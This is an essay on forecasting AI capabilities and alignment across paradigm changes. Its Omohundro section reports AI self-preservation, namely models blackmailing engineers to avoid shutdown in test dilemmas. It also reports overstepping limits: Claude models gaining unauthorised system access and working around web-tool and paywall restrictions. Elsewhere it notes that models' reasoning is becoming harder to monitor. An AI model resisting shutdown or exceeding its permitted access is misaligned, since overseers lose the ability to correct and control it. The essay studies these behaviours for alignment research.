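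AI's history includes both steady progress and a slow change of paradigm. Computer chess ratings kept rising through the funding collapses of the 1970s and 1980s, whereas neural networks took 26 years to go from a working training method to dominance. Trends can also slow down. World population seemed to grow exponentially for a long time, but its growth rate has been falling since the 1960s, and no new source of growth has restored it.

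How long it takes for a new method to replace the current one probably depends on whether the new one already works on a small scale. Developers had used reinforcement learning for years before pre-training slowed, so the switch took months. In the 1980s, neural networks could read digits but lacked the data and computers to do much more. Extending a curve past the limits of its current method therefore also means forecasting when the next method will be ready.

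## What the record implies for AI systems unlike today's

If another method replaces deep learning, only some of what people have learned about AI will still hold, and forecasters disagree about how to tell in advance which parts will. Some rely mainly on measurements of current systems, some rely mainly on principles that should apply to any intelligent system, and others choose between the two depending on the question. The choice affects forecasts of AI capabilities, but it matters even more for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because the systems that worry people most do not exist yet.

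### The case for measurement

Experiments can expose mistakes that arguments often can't. LeCun had a plausible reason for thinking that text could never teach a model that an object resting on a table moves when the table does, and it took GPT-4 to refute him. Safety researchers have increasingly acted on this lesson. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, moved away from trying to reverse-engineer them. The team now works directly on problems it considers important for safe human-level AI and measures its progress by experiment. Anthropic's team made a similar change. It now favours research likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

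A researcher can take this position without believing the paradigm will last. Nobody can run experiments on a method that hasn't been invented, and some findings about language models may also hold for whatever follows them.

### The case for general principles

The opposing worry is that later systems may lack the property that made earlier ones behave well. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues this in his 2025 essays "Foom & Doom". He expects a brain-like paradigm to replace language models, with AI that learns mainly by planning and pursuing rewards. In his view, language models behave fairly well largely because they imitate people, so their good behaviour is poor evidence about a system that learns in another way. He also expects very rapid progress once someone finds the new method, so he is arguing for both a new paradigm and a jump.

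Some people who work on current models have a similar worry that doesn't depend on a new paradigm. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose, he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a median human would. He is still very worried about later models. Researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, have long said that the hard problems begin at about human level.

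General principles can remain relevant when AI methods change. But if the hard problems begin only at human level, good behaviour by weaker systems is little evidence against MIRI's view, and decisive evidence would come only once mistakes had become dangerous.

### Choosing by question

In March 2025, Erdil proposed trusting trends only for tasks AI can already do a little, and this rule has fit later events fairly well. Extending the trend in METR's time horizon was off by less than a year, whereas nobody could have predicted from the early ARC-AGI-3 scores how fast they would rise.

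For the tasks AI can't do, Erdil reasons from first principles and starts, like one of Cotra's anchors, from the computation a brain performs by the age of 30. Developers can already match that amount, and the data one person learns from, for most tasks, so he concludes that they mainly lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He then asks how much computation researchers must spend before they find one. Evolution found one with less than 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit he takes from thermodynamics, and AI developers had already spent between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. He assumes that each further tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, and expects about three of them by 2030. Starting from 10³⁰, the chance of success by then is

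3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

Starting from 10²⁶, the probability is 3/19, or about 16%. Erdil halves the 20% to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If the upper limit were 10⁴⁰, the 20% would become 30%. Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra's biological anchors applies here too, since the amount of computation evolution used may have little relation to the amount researchers need.

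Erdil's prediction about the order of events is more useful. He argues that people have very efficient algorithms for seeing and moving but not for scientific reasoning, so AI should match them at science sooner than at seeing and moving. Within two years AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but it still could not cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, one of Marcus's five tests.

*More Is Different for AI* (Steinhardt, 2022) contrasts two ways of reasoning about AI. People with the "Engineering" worldview, including most machine-learning researchers, extend trends from experiments, while those with the "Philosophy" worldview rely more on thought experiments about very capable systems. Steinhardt finds neither satisfactory, because larger systems can behave in qualitatively different ways. For example, a 2021 study found that training models to follow instructions made small ones worse at new tasks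 and large ones better. A researcher who had tested only small models would have concluded that the training hurt performance on new tasks.

Steinhardt argues that anyone who accepts the Engineering view has reason to consider the Philosophy view too. If past systems changed qualitatively as they grew, extending that pattern means expecting more such changes, and thought experiments are one way to imagine them. Such thought experiments lead him to predict that future systems will fail in ways no existing system does, perhaps too suddenly for developers to wait for the failures to appear before preparing. But he also thinks Philosophy underrates experiments, whose findings apply to new systems surprisingly well.

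A commenter objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden changes came from experiments, and asked whether Philosophy, the approach that relies on thought experiments, had ever made better predictions. Steinhardt replied that each approach has its own strengths. He thought most of the field would give experiments 95% of the weight, while he favoured closer to half. The objection is a good one, because thought experiments don't necessarily catch the changes that trends miss.

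Some of the changes may also be less fundamental than they look. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) calls a property emergent when a simpler, higher-level description can replace the detailed mechanism. By that definition, a sudden rise in a test score is not enough to show that a new ability has emerged.

### Omohundro's drives

Safety arguments made before language models existed offer a test of general principles. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" would have certain drives, including drives to protect themselves from harm and to acquire resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted".

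Suppose an AI runs a research project that has a 90% chance of success if the AI keeps working and a 30% chance if its operators shut it down. If it cares only about the project, it will resist shutdown even without a fear of death, unless resisting lowers the chance of success by more than the 60 percentage points it gains by staying on. For the same reason, it will seek money and computing power, which help with almost any goal. To prevent this behaviour, designers have to make the AI care about something besides the project, such as obeying its operators.

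In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical piece of reasoning that almost exactly matches Omohundro's argument. The model wrote that decommissioning would end its ability to serve its assigned goal.

But Kutasov and colleagues think the model took the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted like an AI in the science fiction it had read. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour. If they are right, Omohundro predicted the behaviour but not its cause. The cause matters for a new paradigm because an AI that had never read such stories could not copy them, but it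 could still work out that being shut down would stop it from reaching its goal.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. All four happened during cybersecurity tests for which the testers had removed some safeguards. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds milder cases, such as Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool.

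In the milder cases, Claude sought access because it helped with a task, as Omohundro would expect, but on a small scale and with little effect on the world. None of the incidents clearly involved a model protecting itself or storing resources for later. The incidents are some evidence against Mark Waser's 2008 reply to such arguments, that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics.

Minsky once speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build more computers. Claude proved the hypothesis without doing anything like that. This is reassuring about Claude but only weak evidence against Omohundro's argument, because a mathematician was guiding the work and Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid harmful behaviour.

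### Whether AI would understand human values

In an early essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie could grant the wish by throwing her out. Many readers took such stories as a forecast that AI would not understand what people value, and concluded from GPT-4 that it had failed. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, rejects this reading but thinks Yudkowsky and his colleagues made a related mistake.

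Barnett separates understanding human values from specifying them. An AI that understands them might still lie or stay silent. Specifying them means having something people can consult about how good any outcome is. Barnett quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI. By 2023 anyone could ask GPT-4 whether a flooded room was a good outcome and usually get a sensible answer. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem had proved easier than MIRI expected, and that MIRI's researchers should be more optimistic.

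Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He had stressed the complexity of human values because developers have to get those values into the AI's own preferences, and the more complex the values are, the less likely this is to happen by luck.

One commenter suggested that, on Barnett's view, language models make the target simpler, because a developer can now give the short instruction "ask GPT what's good". Another objected that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short and solves nothing. A third replied that, unlike a stranger on the phone, a language model can be part of the AI and use all its knowledge.

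Barnett has the better case about specifying everyday judgments, and Yudkowsky is right that a good answer from GPT-4 does not show what a more powerful AI would do. The disagreement about timing is easier to settle. Barnett quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's admitting that neither the colleague nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched people at general science. If the two had published the order in which they expected events to happen, others could have scored it.

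Yudkowsky also argued that deep learning made alignment much less likely to succeed because networks are hard to understand. He saw language models as a small improvement, since sentences that people can read might be central to an AI's thinking. That advantage has since weakened without a change of paradigm. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

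Few of these claims were precise enough to score as written. Omohundro did not define "sufficiently advanced", and if a system behaves well, someone can always say that its designers counteracted the drives. A narrower version of his claim is testable, namely that some capable models will resist shutdown although nobody trained them to. It came true in 2025, in tests that used fictional dilemmas. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with Yudkowsky in the discussion, proposed a good test of his own view. He would change his mind if developers could make language models impossible to trick into breaking their rules, without using extra filters.

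| Claim | Has it held so far? | Precise enough to score? |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, 2008: advanced AI protects itself and seeks resources unless designers prevent it | Partly, for disputed reasons | Only in a reduced form |
| Soares, 2016: safely extracting human preferences is hard | Doubtful for everyday judgments | No |
| Yudkowsky: making AI care about human values is the hard part | Open | No |
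| Steinhardt, 2022: future systems fail in ways that existing ones don't | Yes, if blackmail by AI agents counts | Partly, but no date |
| Barnett, 2023: AI soon judges outcomes about as reliably as people | Largely, for everyday cases | Only after agreeing on a test |
| Erdil, 2025: AI matches people at science before perception and movement | So far yes | Yes, for the order |
| Byrnes, 2025: a brain-like paradigm replaces language models | Open | Partly |

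### How far alignment training carries over

Findings about alignment don't always carry over even between uses of the same model. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training took place in ordinary chats. That was sufficient while people mainly chatted with models, but it did not prepare models to act on their own with tools. The researchers think this gap was largely responsible for the blackmail.

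They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
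| The same approach with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Examples of advising people who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice examples differed most from the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. They still worked as well as the largest set of examples similar to the test, which had 28 times as much text, and did better on a separate, broader check of the model's behaviour. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on broader checks, so a developer who looked only at the test would have been too optimistic.

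Other experiments used stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. These stories and documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although they did not target blackmail, and the benefits survived later reinforcement learning. This supports Steinhardt's view that some findings carry over surprisingly far. But Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models. They also saw improvements when they used the methods on later Claude models, but had no systematic evidence of how the effects change with model size.

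Seven months later Lindsey, at the same company, gave a less encouraging assessment, saying that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true because the earlier results came from the methods that worked best, but those results are then a poor guide to what alignment training usually achieves.

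The same training can also have different effects on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different values, then gave both identical alignment training, and the models ended up with different values. If earlier training can change the result this much, we shouldn't expect the same alignment training to work unchanged on a system that learned from something other than text.

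Whether a finding carries over to a new kind of AI system therefore depends on which feature of the original system produced it. If Claude blackmails because it imitates fiction, the finding should carry over to other systems trained on human writing, whatever their design. If it blackmails because it pursues goals, the finding should carry over to any system that pursues goals, including the kind Byrnes expects. Testing a model on situations unlike its training should remain useful in either case, even if the measured rates don't carry over.

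### Combining two forecasts

A forecaster who is unsure whether the paradigm will last can make one forecast for each case and combine them. If r is the chance of replacement, P₁ the forecast if the paradigm lasts, and P₂ the forecast if it is replaced, then

P = (1 − r) × P₁ + r × P₂

Suppose the questions are whether AI will be able to do nearly all remote jobs by the end of 2035, and whether a particular alignment method that works today will still work then. All four of these probabilities are assumed, purely for illustration:

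- remote jobs: 60% if the paradigm lasts, 50% if it is replaced
- alignment method: 70% if the paradigm lasts, 20% if it is replaced

The history of AI gives only a crude estimate of r. On a strict count, the dominant method changed once between 1957 and 2026, from hand-written rules to deep learning. At one change in 69 years, the chance of another within nine years is 1 − e^(−9/69), or about 12%. If language models and reasoning models also count as new paradigms, there were three changes, which raises the chance to about 32%. The last row assumes a 90% chance, for someone who, like Byrnes, expects a replacement.

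| Chance of replacement | AI can do remote jobs | Alignment method still works |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 59% | 64% |
| 32% | 57% | 54% |
| 90% | 51% | 25% |

With these numbers, the chance of replacement hardly affects the forecast about jobs but greatly affects the one about alignment. However, the second row is mistaken because it counts reasoning models as a new paradigm but gives the alignment method only a 20% chance of surviving a replacement. A change as mild as the arrival of reasoning models would probably do less damage. If the method has a 50% chance of surviving such a change, the forecast is 0.68 × 70% + 0.32 × 50% ≈ 64%, the same as in the first row. A forecaster can define a paradigm broadly or narrowly but has to use the same definition to estimate the chance of replacement and the chance that the method survives it.

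The jobs forecast is also less stable than it looks, because the assumed 50% averages two very different cases. If language models stall and researchers have to search for a replacement, the chance of AI doing remote jobs by 2035 might be 20%. If somebody finds a much better method while language models are still improving, it might be 80%. A forecaster who puts the chance of replacement at 90% would therefore get 24% if every replacement follows a stall and 78% if every replacement follows a discovery. Two people can agree that the paradigm will very likely be replaced and still disagree widely about how soon AI will be able to do remote jobs.
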